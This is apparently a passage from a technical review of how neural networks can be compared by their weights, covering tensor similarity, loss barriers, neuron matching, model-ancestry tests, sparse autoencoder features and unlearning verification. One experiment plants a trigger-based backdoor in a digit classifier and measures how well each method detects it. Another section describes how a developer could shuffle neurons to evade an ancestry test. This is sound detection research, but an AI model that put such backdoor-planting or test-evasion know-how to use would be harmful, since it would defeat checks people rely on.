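| Shape metric with reorderings | Reordering | If you rescale neurons or add spare ones |
| Shape metric with rotations | Rotation and reflection | If you rescale single neurons or add spare ones |
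| Shape metric with linear maps | Any invertible linear map | If you add spare neurons |
| ReLU-specific measures | Reordering, positive rescaling | If you add spare neurons |

All the activation measures also leave out what the later layers do, so they can't distinguish network A from network C in the two-neuron example.

### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues set out three criteria for a better measure. It should depend only on the networks, not on a sample of data. It should stay the same under any transformation that preserves the function. It should also take little compute for large networks, which in their view rules out random sampling because its error shrinks slowly as samples are added. Output distances fail the first criterion, and the cosine between two weight vectors fails the second. Their own measure, tensor similarity, meets the criteria by changing the kind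 of network being compared.

In place of ReLU neurons, these networks use bilinear layers. A bilinear neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. In matrix form, a layer computes

D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

where L and R hold the weights of the two sums, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and D combines the products into outputs. Adding a constant 1 to the input takes care of biases. If you multiply everything out, each output i is a sum of terms Aᵢⱼₖ·xⱼ·xₖ, with

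Aᵢⱼₖ = Σ Dᵢₕ·Lₕⱼ·Rₕₖ, summed over the neurons h

The numbers Aᵢⱼₖ form a three-dimensional array called the weight tensor. Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms of this sum, and when a neuron's weights are rescaled, the scale factors cancel in the product. The tensor is therefore unchanged by the symmetries that make raw weights hard to compare.

Two tensors can still differ when they represent the same function. Suppose one neuron computes x₁·x₂ and another computes x₂·x₁. The first tensor has its 1 in position (1, 2) and the second in position (2, 1), so the cosine between them is 0. Replacing both Aᵢⱼₖ and Aᵢₖⱼ by their average fixes this. Each tensor then has ½ in both positions, and the cosine is 1. The average is the symmetric part of the tensor. The discarded antisymmetric part never affects the output because it multiplies xⱼxₖ and xₖxⱼ by opposite numbers. Two bilinear layers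 therefore compute the same function exactly when their symmetric parts are equal.

You could now take the ordinary cosine between the symmetric parts. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer an inner product related to behaviour, the average of the product of the two networks' outputs over random inputs from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. For polynomials you can calculate this average exactly from the weights. If a layer has one output and no constant term, its symmetric part is a matrix. For two such matrices S and T the inner product is

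2·tr(ST) + tr(S)·tr(T)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by the corresponding lengths gives a similarity between −1 and 1. The functions x₁² and x₂², for example, have a similarity of 1/3. Their ordinary cosine is 0, but their outputs are never negative, so they have something in common on average.

The similarity is therefore 1 exactly when one network's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the cosine between two vectors is 1 only if they point in the same direction. Multiplying the output by such a factor, like Pittorino and colleagues' scaling of the last layer, preserves a classifier's answers but not its confidence.

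Stacking layers raises the polynomial's degree, and the full tensor quickly becomes too large to store. The method avoids building it by working layer by layer. It computes the inner product of every neuron in one network's first layer with every neuron in the other's, then uses these inner products to compute those for the next layer, and so on. Each bilinear layer takes only a few matrix products.

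This shortcut weakens the guarantee because it symmetrises each layer separately. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another does the same with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. Both compute x₁x₂x₃x₄, but no first-layer neuron in one has anything in common with a first-layer neuron in the other, so the table after the first layer contains only zeros and the final similarity is 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that symmetrising the whole tensor would take too much computation. For deep networks, a score of 1 still implies the same function up to a factor, but two networks with the same function can score well below 1.

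### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer on about 73,000 pictures of house-number digits from SVHN, a dataset drawn from Google Street View. They started with the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit at a time up to 9. After a control stage with all ten digits, they continued training without the 9s, then added them back. Each stage lasted 20 passes through the data.

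When the 9s disappeared from training, tensor similarity to the network that had just learned all ten digits fell clearly, and it recovered when they returned. CKA on the logits and the cosine between the weights showed the same pattern much more weakly. You can also restrict tensor similarity to the part of the tensor that produces one output. For the output "9", the network trained without 9s resembled the networks that had never seen a 9 and was nearly perpendicular to those trained on all digits.

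One variant compared separate runs. It used a second network, trained from a different seed, and measured the change in that network's weight tensor from before it learned the 9s to after. The first network's similarity to this change fell and rose in the same way as before, so what one run learned about the digit 9 was recognisable in another without matching neurons. This is encouraging for comparisons across runs, but learning a whole class of digits is a much larger change than deleting a handful of pictures.

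The second experiment trained a single bilinear layer on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks on this task often show "grokking", in which they first memorise the training examples and only much later learn to solve new ones. Here the similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the untrained network, the memorising network and the final solution. They also showed that the network was still reorganising after its accuracy on new pairs had jumped to 100%, which the accuracy curve alone would not have revealed.

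In the third experiment, on the backdoored house-number reader, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues put the black diamond on 10% of the training pictures. The attack worked on 96% of pictures with the diamond, while accuracy on clean test pictures stayed at 81%. They measured how clearly each method separated the checkpoints before the attack from those after it by taking the average similarity within the two groups and subtracting the average similarity between them.

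| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean pictures | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on pictures with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity worked best for detecting the backdoor unless the trigger was already known, in which case comparing outputs worked best. But the test compared checkpoints from one training process, with clean checkpoints available for reference. Someone comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one would see a similarity below 1 even without a backdoor. Without a noise floor from several retrained models, they couldn't tell whether a backdoor or a different seed was responsible.

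The last experiment used a language model with two attention layers and 2.9 million weights, trained on about 4 billion tokens. Its attention was also polynomial, multiplying two sets of scores instead of using softmax. Across 101 checkpoints, the other measures mostly separated the earliest ones from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct phases with sharp transitions. Nobody knows the correct phases, so the result shows that the method runs on a small transformer and is sensitive, but not that the phases it finds are correct. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say they showed more thoroughly that the method can detect changes than that it can attribute them to particular components.

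They also tested how much the Gaussian inputs matter. They trained small networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine distributions and using five seeds for each. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the outputs on actual data was above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth. In the ninth, the fourth number was always −10, so many weights hardly affected the answer on real data, but tensor similarity still counted them. Photographs and text also cover only some of the possible inputs, so differences that never affect two models' behaviour in practice could lower their tensor similarity.

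### Could ordinary networks have such a measure?

Tensor similarity requires polynomial networks, which excludes standard transformers because softmax, SiLU and the usual normalisation steps are not polynomials. Even the small language model needed a special normalisation, which divided by a number computed from the first token only. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) describes bilinear layers as a "drop-in replacement" for current activation functions, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that such models perform about as well as ordinary ones. But a company would have to choose the architecture before training. The method can't be applied to a model that already uses SwiGLU, even though SwiGLU differs from a bilinear layer only by applying SiLU to one of the two factors.

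Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that present-day networks "do not appear to admit" a measure that meets all three criteria. They don't prove this, but results from complexity theory support much of it. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) study the problem of deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function. For networks with two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can always solve it quickly unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

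The proof turns a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables into a ReLU network. If no assignment of the variables makes the formula true, the network outputs zero everywhere. If some assignment does, the output rises to 1/(n + 1) at the corresponding input and returns to zero a short distance away. This rise could occur at any of 2ⁿ inputs. Checking whether the network computes the same function as one that always outputs zero therefore determines whether the formula has a solution, which is the standard example of a hard problem. Any measure that takes a particular value exactly when two functions are equal would also determine this, so it can't be computed quickly for all deep ReLU networks unless P = NP.

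Checking equivalence remains hard even if small differences are allowed. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it is also coNP-complete to decide whether the outputs of two ReLU networks always differ by less than a given amount on a given set of inputs.

Polynomials are easier to compare because two polynomials that agree throughout some region, however small, agree everywhere. A bilinear network computes a polynomial, so a backdoor in it must change the output on almost all inputs, if only slightly, whereas a backdoor in a ReLU network can change the output on only a few.

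The claim is too strong for networks with one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can decide whether two such ReLU networks are equal. If the networks have no biases, there is even an exact counterpart to tensor similarity. The average product of two ReLU neurons with incoming weights u and v, over Gaussian inputs, is

‖u‖·‖v‖·(sin φ + (π − φ)·cos φ) / 2π

where φ is the angle between u and v. To get the inner product of two networks, you multiply this by the neurons' outgoing weights and add up all pairs. In the two-neuron example, A and B have a similarity of 1, while A and C have a similarity of 5/13, or 0.38. This measure needs no data, respects every symmetry and takes little time to compute. So the difficulty comes from combining ReLU with depth, and not from ReLU alone.

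Deep networks can still be compared approximately. The simplest way is to run both networks on Gaussian noise and compare the outputs, which works for any architecture that takes numbers as input. Halving the error requires four times as many samples, so this method fails the third criterion as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues state it, though a few thousand samples would be enough for many purposes. A more serious problem is that the samples will probably miss a small bump in one network's function.

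Another option is an upper limit on how much the outputs can differ. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, consider every path from an input (or a bias) to an output and multiply the weights along it. The list of these products, Φ(θ), doesn't change when you rescale neurons. For any input x, the outputs of two networks with weights θ and θ′ satisfy

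‖f(θ, x) − f(θ′, x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value. The bound requires no data and applies to deep ReLU networks, including those with residual connections. It holds for every input, including those inside a bump. Nearly equal path products guarantee nearly equal functions, but the functions can also be nearly equal when the products differ a lot.

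The bound requires that no weight has opposite signs in the two networks, because networks with the same path products can otherwise have different outputs. For example, ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) both have a path product of 1, since (−1)·(−1) = 1, but at x = 1 they output 1 and 0. Small training steps usually preserve the signs, so the bound may apply to a model before and after light unlearning. Separate runs will almost certainly have weights with opposite signs, and reordering the neurons changes the list of path products. To use the bound on an unlearned model and a retrained one, you would have to match their neurons first, and even then some signs would probably still differ. The bound also doesn't cover attention, so it doesn't apply to transformers.

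## Are independently trained networks the same once their neurons are matched?

An alignment algorithm returns a matching even if two networks have nothing in common, so you need a separate test of how well the matched networks fit together. The most popular test is to blend their weights and check whether the resulting network still works.

### The loss barrier

Write L(θ) for the average loss of a network with weights θ on some dataset. As t goes from 0 to 1, the blend (1 − t)·θ_A + t·θ_B moves in a straight line from network A to network B. The loss barrier is the most that the loss on this line rises above the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

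barrier(A, B) = max over t of { L((1 − t)·θ_A + t·θ_B) − [(1 − t)·L(θ_A) + t·L(θ_B)] }

The expression in curly brackets is zero at both ends, so the barrier can't be negative. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the correct answers are 6 at x = 2 and 2 at x = −1, and the loss is the average squared error. A and B both have a loss of zero. The network halfway between them has the weights (−1.5, −0.75, 1.75, 3.5) and outputs 0 and 5.25. Its squared errors are 36 and 10.6, so the barrier is 23.3. If you swap B's neurons first, the halfway network outputs 6.75 and 2.25, and the barrier drops to 0.31. Rescaling B's neurons as well removes the barrier, because the two weight vectors are then identical.

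We therefore can't tell from a high barrier before alignment whether two networks compute the same function. The drop to 44% accuracy between Konda's elliptic-curve networks could be due only to their neurons not being matched.

### Do all runs end in the same valley?

In 2021, Entezari and others conjectured that the neurons of most trained networks can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of the networks. These runs would then all end in a single valley of the loss, and the many valleys we seem to see would be copies of it with the neurons in different orders. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) recounts the first evidence, which was indirect. Entezari and others made shuffled copies of one trained network and found that the barriers between the copies were about as high as those between separate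 runs. The conjecture predicts this finding, but the finding doesn't show that separate runs are shuffled copies.

In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues provided stronger support with three matching methods. On handwritten digits, all three removed the barrier between networks with different seeds. After weight matching or learned matching, a blend of the two networks had a lower loss on test pictures than either network alone.

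On harder tasks, matching removed the barrier only in wide networks. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet20, at several widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the standard width, a barrier remained after weight matching. It shrank as the networks got wider and reached zero for large ResNets. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67% but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect a wider network would have done better. In narrow networks, the barrier may remain because the algorithm missed a good ordering of the neurons or because reordering is not the only symmetry that matters.

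Blending itself can also create a barrier. The ResNets with zero barrier used layer normalisation. Theus and colleagues mention later work that extended the result to networks with batch normalisation by recalculating the stored averages and spreads for the blended network. In those networks, part of the barrier came from these outdated statistics rather than from badly matched neurons.

The conjecture covers only networks produced by ordinary training. The two hand-built networks that check x₁ and x₂ in opposite layers are both perfectly accurate, but no reordering of their neurons connects them. If separate training runs do share a valley after reordering, something about training must cause it.

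### One reordering for several networks

Sharma and colleagues point out that people have used the conjecture to mean two different things. Weak connectivity means that any two networks can be connected by reordering neurons, but each pair may need a different reordering. Strong connectivity means that a single reordering of each network is enough to connect every pair. Only the strong version would put all runs in a single valley, and earlier experiments had tested only the weak one.

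They tested the strong version by training three networks, aligning the first two to the third, and measuring the barrier between the first two. The barrier was much higher than when they aligned those two directly to each other. It fell as the networks got wider, so strong connectivity may hold for very wide networks. At ordinary widths, there is evidence only for good matches between pairs, and these matches can contradict each other, as in the earlier example with X, Y and Z.

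However, a single reordering of neurons can match two networks throughout training. Sharma and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, found a reordering that matched the finished networks, and applied it to earlier checkpoints. The error rate rose by about 70 percentage points along the line between the weights of the unmatched finished networks. With the reordering, it rose by only 3 to 8 points at any stage of training.

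This result also shows that a matching algorithm can miss a good reordering even when one exists. Ainsworth and colleagues had found no connectivity early in training. When Sharma and colleagues ran weight matching on the early checkpoints, it failed until about 80 passes through the data, but the reordering they found by matching the finished networks worked for the early checkpoints too.

A further experiment suggests that matched neurons have similar functions. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of one network's weights and retrained it, which gave them a list of weights the network didn't need. They then reordered a second network's neurons to match the first, reset its weights to an earlier state, removed the listed weights, and retrained it. The second network reached full accuracy with only about 7% of its weights left. Without the reordering, it fell short of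 full accuracy at every level of pruning.

### Transformers

To test their alignment methods, Theus and colleagues trained small image transformers from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. They also trained two small GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
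| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The methods in the last two rows differ only in whether they could rotate the residual stream or just reorder its coordinates. Allowing rotation removed the rest of the barrier between the image transformers and about three quarters of what was left between the language models. Learned matching tunes the rotation so that the blended network performs well, but the rotation is an exact symmetry, so the aligned network still computes its original function. The zero barriers therefore show that an alignment connecting the networks exists.

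Sweeney trained two language models with 10 million weights on the same text from different seeds. The barrier between them was 1.68 without alignment, 0.66 after reordering the coordinates, and 0.42 when he also allowed sign flips. Again, using more of the symmetry group lowered the barrier but did not remove it.

Alignment works less well on larger datasets. Tran and colleagues ran their retraining test on more models and replaced larger parts of each transformer, again retraining only those parts. When they replaced only the first attention layer, or all the attention layers, the retrained networks were linearly connected after alignment. When they replaced all the attention and feed-forward layers, which comes closest to a separate run, only networks trained on small datasets were connected. Barriers remained on ImageNet and three large text collections, even after they tried many orders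 of the attention heads.

Tran and colleagues summarise their results as showing that encoders, which read a whole input at once, connect, while decoders, which predict text one token at a time, may not. But their ImageNet models are encoders and also failed to connect, so the size of the task may matter more than the type of transformer. The choice of symmetries may also matter, since Tran and colleagues matched heads and feed-forward neurons, while Theus and colleagues also rotated the residual stream.

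They warn that such failures can't prove that no connecting alignment exists, because nobody can verify that an algorithm has found the best alignment. Ainsworth and colleagues likewise call the original conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width, because there are too many reorderings to check.

### Connected networks can compute different functions

Two networks can compute very different functions even if, after alignment, the loss stays low all along the line between them. The barrier measures only the loss, so a low barrier doesn't show that the networks are the same.

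Suppose a model has a single weight, f(x) = ax, and the only training example is x = 1, with a correct output of 2. The models with a = 1 and a = 3 each have a squared error of 1. Every model with a between 1 and 3 has a smaller error, so the barrier is zero. But the two models give different outputs at every input except zero. At x = 10, for example, the outputs are 10 and 30.

Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 between two ResNet20 networks. The first got 20% of the pictures from classes 0 to 49 and 80% of those from classes 50 to 99, and the second got the rest. After weight matching, a blend of their weights had a lower test loss across all the classes than either network. So two networks can blend well even if they share no training examples and have seen very different proportions of each class. A low barrier between an unlearned model and a retrained one would therefore be poor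 evidence that both had learned from the same data.

The barrier also depends on the dataset used to measure it. A backdoor that never acts on ordinary pictures doesn't change either network's loss on them, so the barrier on those pictures could be zero with or without the backdoor. Researchers also sometimes call networks connected when the barrier isn't zero. Sharma and colleagues use "essentially linearly connected" for pairs whose barrier has fallen a lot, including the 3-to-8-point cases above.

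### Models with a common ancestor

Networks that share part of their training are much easier to compare. Sharma and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers copied a partly trained network and continued training the two copies with different batch orders. If the copies were made late enough, there was no barrier between them at the end of training, even without matching their neurons. About 3% of the way through training was late enough for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and about 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Copies that separated earlier had large barriers between them, despite having the same starting weights.

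A retrained model may therefore end up in a different valley from the original even if a shared seed gives both the same starting weights, because leaving out the forget set changes the batches from the beginning of training.

The public language models that Sweeney compared show the same divide. Among descendants of one base model, 96.2 to 100% of coordinates stay in place, while only 0.5 to 3.1% match across separate pretraining runs. The difference is large enough to reconstruct a family tree. DeepSeek built its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and all of the model's coordinates matched those in the same positions in its parent. When Sweeney compared it with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a sibling of the parent, 91.5% did. Only 0.2% did for Qwen2-1.5B, which is from the previous generation.

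Sweeney also fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one on news articles and one on customer reviews. A plain average of their weights classified 91.2% of the news articles correctly. After he shuffled the coordinates of one copy and flipped some of their signs, the average scored 27.0%. Aligning the copies before averaging brought accuracy back to 91.3%.

The few coordinates that match across separate pretraining runs seem to have weakly related effects. Between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and sign on encyclopedia articles, maths problems and code. Ten of them had a negative sign, meaning that an increase in one model's coordinate corresponded to a decrease in its partner. Sweeney pushed each of these ten in one model and its partner in the other, and compared how the outputs changed. The output changes had an average correlation of 0.185 when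 he reversed the second push, as the negative sign requires, −0.010 when he didn't, and 0.022 when he pushed a random coordinate instead.

### Testing whether two models are independent

Because descendants keep their neurons in place, you can test statistically whether two models share an ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if each started from its own random weights, even if both were then trained on the same data.

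The test relies on the order of neurons in a new network being arbitrary. Ordinary training treats all neurons in a layer alike, so shuffling them before training would produce the same finished network with its neurons shuffled. If two models are independent, every possible matching between their neurons is therefore equally likely to be the best one, however similar the neurons are. If one model descends from the other, the best matching will mostly pair neuron 1 with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on.

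Zhu and colleagues apply this to language models with SwiGLU layers as follows:

1. In each feed-forward layer, match the neurons of the two models by the cosine similarity of their "up" weights, using an assignment algorithm.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between each neuron's position in one model and its partner's position in the other.
3. Convert the correlation into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high between independent models.
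4. Combine the p-values of all the layers into one.

Researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture for common ancestry. The test identified all 69 pairs that had a common ancestor. For several of Llama 2's descendants, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. One of these was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 further, for 37.5% of the length of its original training.

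Plain weight distance could also show whether two models were related once it was compared with a baseline. The baseline came from shuffling one model's neurons 99 times and measuring the distance to the other model each time. If the models were related, the original distance was smaller than all 99. Earlier researchers had used the raw distance without a baseline and found it unreliable.

Comparing outputs did not reliably show which models were related. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than did those of the first Llama model, which is independent of Llama 2. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that can detect a relationship from outputs, without access to the other model's weights. However, the tester needs the training data of their own model and must either collect a lot of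 text from the other model or retrain several models.

A dishonest developer could defeat the weight test by shuffling the neurons. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which uses the gate and up values that each SwiGLU neuron computes. They run both models on the same text and match the neurons twice, once by gate values and once by up values. Shuffling moves a neuron's gate and up weights together, so the two matchings still agree for related models. The test separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 independent ones.

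If separate runs developed the same neurons in a different order, the gate and up matchings in the second test would agree for independent models too. But for the independent pairs, they agreed no more than chance would predict. These models mostly come from different developers with different data, so Zhu and colleagues also trained two OLMo models with 7 billion weights on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the data order. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the test's p-values were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03.

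The last value could be an early sign of a real correspondence, but even without one, there is a 10% chance that at least one of four values would be that low. Two large language models can evidently go through the early part of the same training without developing matching feed-forward neurons. But 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training data, so the experiment leaves open whether the neurons would match by the end of training.

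Neurons seem to recur when a layer has to reproduce a fixed function. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, replaced one feed-forward layer with a randomly initialised layer of twice the width, and trained it to imitate the old layer's outputs on random inputs. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test still detected the relationship to Llama 2 every time. When a network is trained independently, all its layers develop together, so no layer has a fixed function to reproduce.

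Weights are thus very good evidence of a model's ancestry. An inspector could use such a test to check that a model was retrained from scratch rather than adapted from the old one, as long as the new run didn't reuse the old starting weights. But the p-values are valid whatever data the models were trained on, so the test can't be used to determine which examples were in the training set.

### Do separate runs learn the same features?

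Two runs might still represent the same things even if their individual neurons and coordinates don't correspond. To find what a network represents, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a smaller network trained on the first network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers called features, nearly all of which are zero on any given input. Its decoder has a direction for each feature and rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the directions of the active features. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a topic.

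In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine public runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights. He trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream of one run, applied it to the others, and measured how well it rebuilt their activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative in most of the network. He then used the Procrustes formula to find the rotation that best mapped each run's activations onto those of the original run. With the rotation, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

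McCann concludes that separate runs learn the same features up to a rotation, but his own control experiment weakens this conclusion. Using a much smaller transformer that checks brackets, he gave the SAE random noise with the same averages and covariances as the real activations. The SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 on the noise, nearly as high as the 0.976 to 0.990 it scored on other runs after rotation. A high score therefore mostly shows that the cloud of activations has the right overall shape, which the Procrustes formula is designed to align.

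A more informative test is whether each feature is active on the same pieces of text in both runs. In Pythia-70m, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in two runs from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. Depending on the layer, 15 to 51% of the features then had a correlation above 0.5. So a rotation recovers part of what the runs share, but many features still behave differently.

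McCann also claims that the rotations look uniformly random, which is hard to reconcile with another of his results. When he trained a separate SAE on each run and compared them without any rotation, at least 99% of the decoder directions in the middle layers had a partner in the other run with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was over 0.9. If the runs differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match for each direction among the other SAE's 4,096 should have a cosine of only about 0.2. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and changed little during training.

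In a forum post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann, an independent researcher, says he is confident in the main results but asks readers to scrutinise the claim about random rotations. He also notes that nobody has tested the idea on models with 10 billion weights or more. Sweeney's results suggest that a rotation may explain less in larger models from different releases. Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best rotation had an R² of 0.146 on new text, compared with 0.467 for linear regression.

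SAEs also add randomness of their own. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations of the same model, changing only the SAE's seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. So if SAEs trained separately on two networks differ in 70% of their features, the networks could still be identical.

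The unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across SAE seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the output. The others mostly respond to rare details of spelling or form, and each has little effect. As a group, however, they cover similar directions across seeds, though each SAE divides those directions differently. This suggests comparing the spaces that groups of features span, as well as counting matches between single features.

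### The distance that remains after alignment

In McCann's experiment with bracket-checking transformers, networks that behaved almost identically still had very different weights after alignment. He trained one network, then four more from different seeds with the first one's input and output weights frozen. On test strings, the average KL divergence between the first network's outputs and each other network's outputs was at most 0.0002. He then aligned the weights, allowing for the order of heads and neurons, rescaling, rotations within heads and a rotation of the residual stream. The mean squared difference in each pair's worst-matching weight matrix was still between 0.26 and 0.30, well above the limit of 0.001 he had set in advance for calling the weights the same.

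Some of this distance may come from imperfect matching. McCann's first search left differences of 0.49 to 0.58, and he roughly halved them by adding a final round of gradient descent on the rotation. In the forum post, he argues that no further improvement could reach the limit, because the alignments that suit the weights are far from those that suit the activations. But a failed search can't establish this, as the early checkpoints of Sharma and colleagues show.

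Another part of the distance between the networks comes from weights that barely affect the output. Two of the first network's eight attention heads had almost no influence on its output, although their weights were as large as those of useful heads. Training does not push such heads towards the same weights in different runs, so they add a lot to the distance but almost nothing to the difference in behaviour.

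The networks may also be organised differently inside. McCann switched off one component at a time, such as an attention head, and measured how much the loss rose. After alignment, the effects in the first network had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with those in the others. Finally, the networks may compute different functions, including on inputs that the test strings don't cover.

The distance after alignment adds all of these together and can be misleading. In the two-neuron example, B computes the same function as A and C does not, but after reordering alone, B is still farther from A than C is.

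## Does matching neurons turn weight distance into a test of unlearning?

Researchers have used weight distance to judge unlearning for years, mostly without matching neurons first. Matching can remove much of the distance caused by neuron order. But the remaining distance can test unlearning only if the deleted data visibly affect it, and this effect appears small in published results.

### Verification error

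Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, call the distance between an unlearned model and a retrained one the verification error:

v = ‖w″ − w′‖

where w″ stands for the unlearned model's weights and w′ for the retrained model's.

Training is random, so retraining can produce many different models. An unlearning method would be exact if it produced each of them with the same probability as retraining does, but checking this directly would take a great many runs. Thudi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a small verification error is good evidence that these probabilities are close. If the unlearned weights always land close to the retrained ones, the two probability distributions differ in height by at most L·v at any point, where v is the verification error averaged over all orders of the training data and L measures how steep the distributions are. Similar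 weights also give similar outputs on any finite set of inputs, because a network's outputs change continuously with its weights.

The proof assumes that the original and retrained models start from the same weights. Thudi and colleagues point out that without some such assumption the measure can mislead, because merely reordering neurons changes it.

Their experiments avoid this problem through the way they produce the retrained model:

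1. Take a starting network, either untrained or partly trained.
2. Train it on a sequence of batches to get the original model.
3. Go back to the starting network and train it on the same batches in the same order, but leave out the first one. This gives the retrained model.
4. Add the gradient of the first batch back to the original model's final weights, which roughly undoes one update. This gives the unlearned model.

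Both networks start from the same weights and are trained on the same examples in the same order, apart from one batch. Each neuron will usually play the same role in both networks at the end, so the neurons don't need to be matched. The distance between the weights comes from the missing batch, later updates that amplify the difference, and hardware rounding. The early figures were informative because the shared starting point kept the neurons aligned.

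Even here, a small verification error doesn't show that the unlearning step removed much. Thudi and colleagues derive an estimate of the error that needs no retraining:

e = η² · σ · ‖w_t − w_0‖ · (t − 1) / 2

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, t is the number of updates, ‖w_t − w_0‖ is how far training moved the weights, and σ is the strongest curvature of the loss, averaged over training. The estimate correlates strongly with the verification error. For an image classifier trained for varying lengths of time, the correlation was 0.93 from an untrained start and 0.97 from a trained one. For a classifier of film reviews, it was 0.998 across different strengths of a penalty meant to keep the weights near their starting point.

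But the formula has no term for the deleted batch. Across these experiments, the verification error seems to depend largely on how far and how long the network trained. The penalty cut the film-review classifier's verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 and left its accuracy at 92.1%. It probably also brought the original model closer to the retrained one, so you would need to know the distance between those two models to tell how much the unlearning step achieved.

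Verification error also did not track a common privacy measure, the estimated probability that the deleted example was in the unlearned model's training data. Thudi and colleagues trained sets of original, unlearned and retrained models in 27 different ways and found a correlation between the two measures of −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100.

### The same measure in a 2026 framework

Weight distance is still a standard measure. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists it among the ways to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, and rates its guarantee as stronger than that of activation distance. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) include it in a software framework for evaluating unlearning in image classifiers. They call it "layer-wise distance", but it is a single distance for the whole network and equals the verification error.

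The experiments tested the framework on photographs of 105 celebrities, removing one of five people at a time and repeating everything with ten seeds. A ResNet18 started from random weights and a vision transformer (ViT) from pretrained ones. The retrained models never identified the removed person in test photographs. The table shows how often the unlearned models still identified that person, and how far their weights were from the retrained model's.

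| Unlearning method | ResNet18: removed person identified | ResNet18: distance | ViT: removed person identified | ViT: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 29.2% | 31.52 | 0.0% | 105.29 |
| Bad Teacher (imitates an incompetent model on the forget set) | 0.3% | 31.72 | 17.9% | 33.97 |
| UNSIR (damages the network, then repairs it) | 89.4% | 32.25 | 35.5% | 39.38 |
| Random labels for the forget set | 0.0% | 31.98 | 0.0% | 36.92 |
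| Selective synaptic dampening (shrinks weights important to the forget set) | 2.0% | 31.55 | 0.0% | 63.38 |
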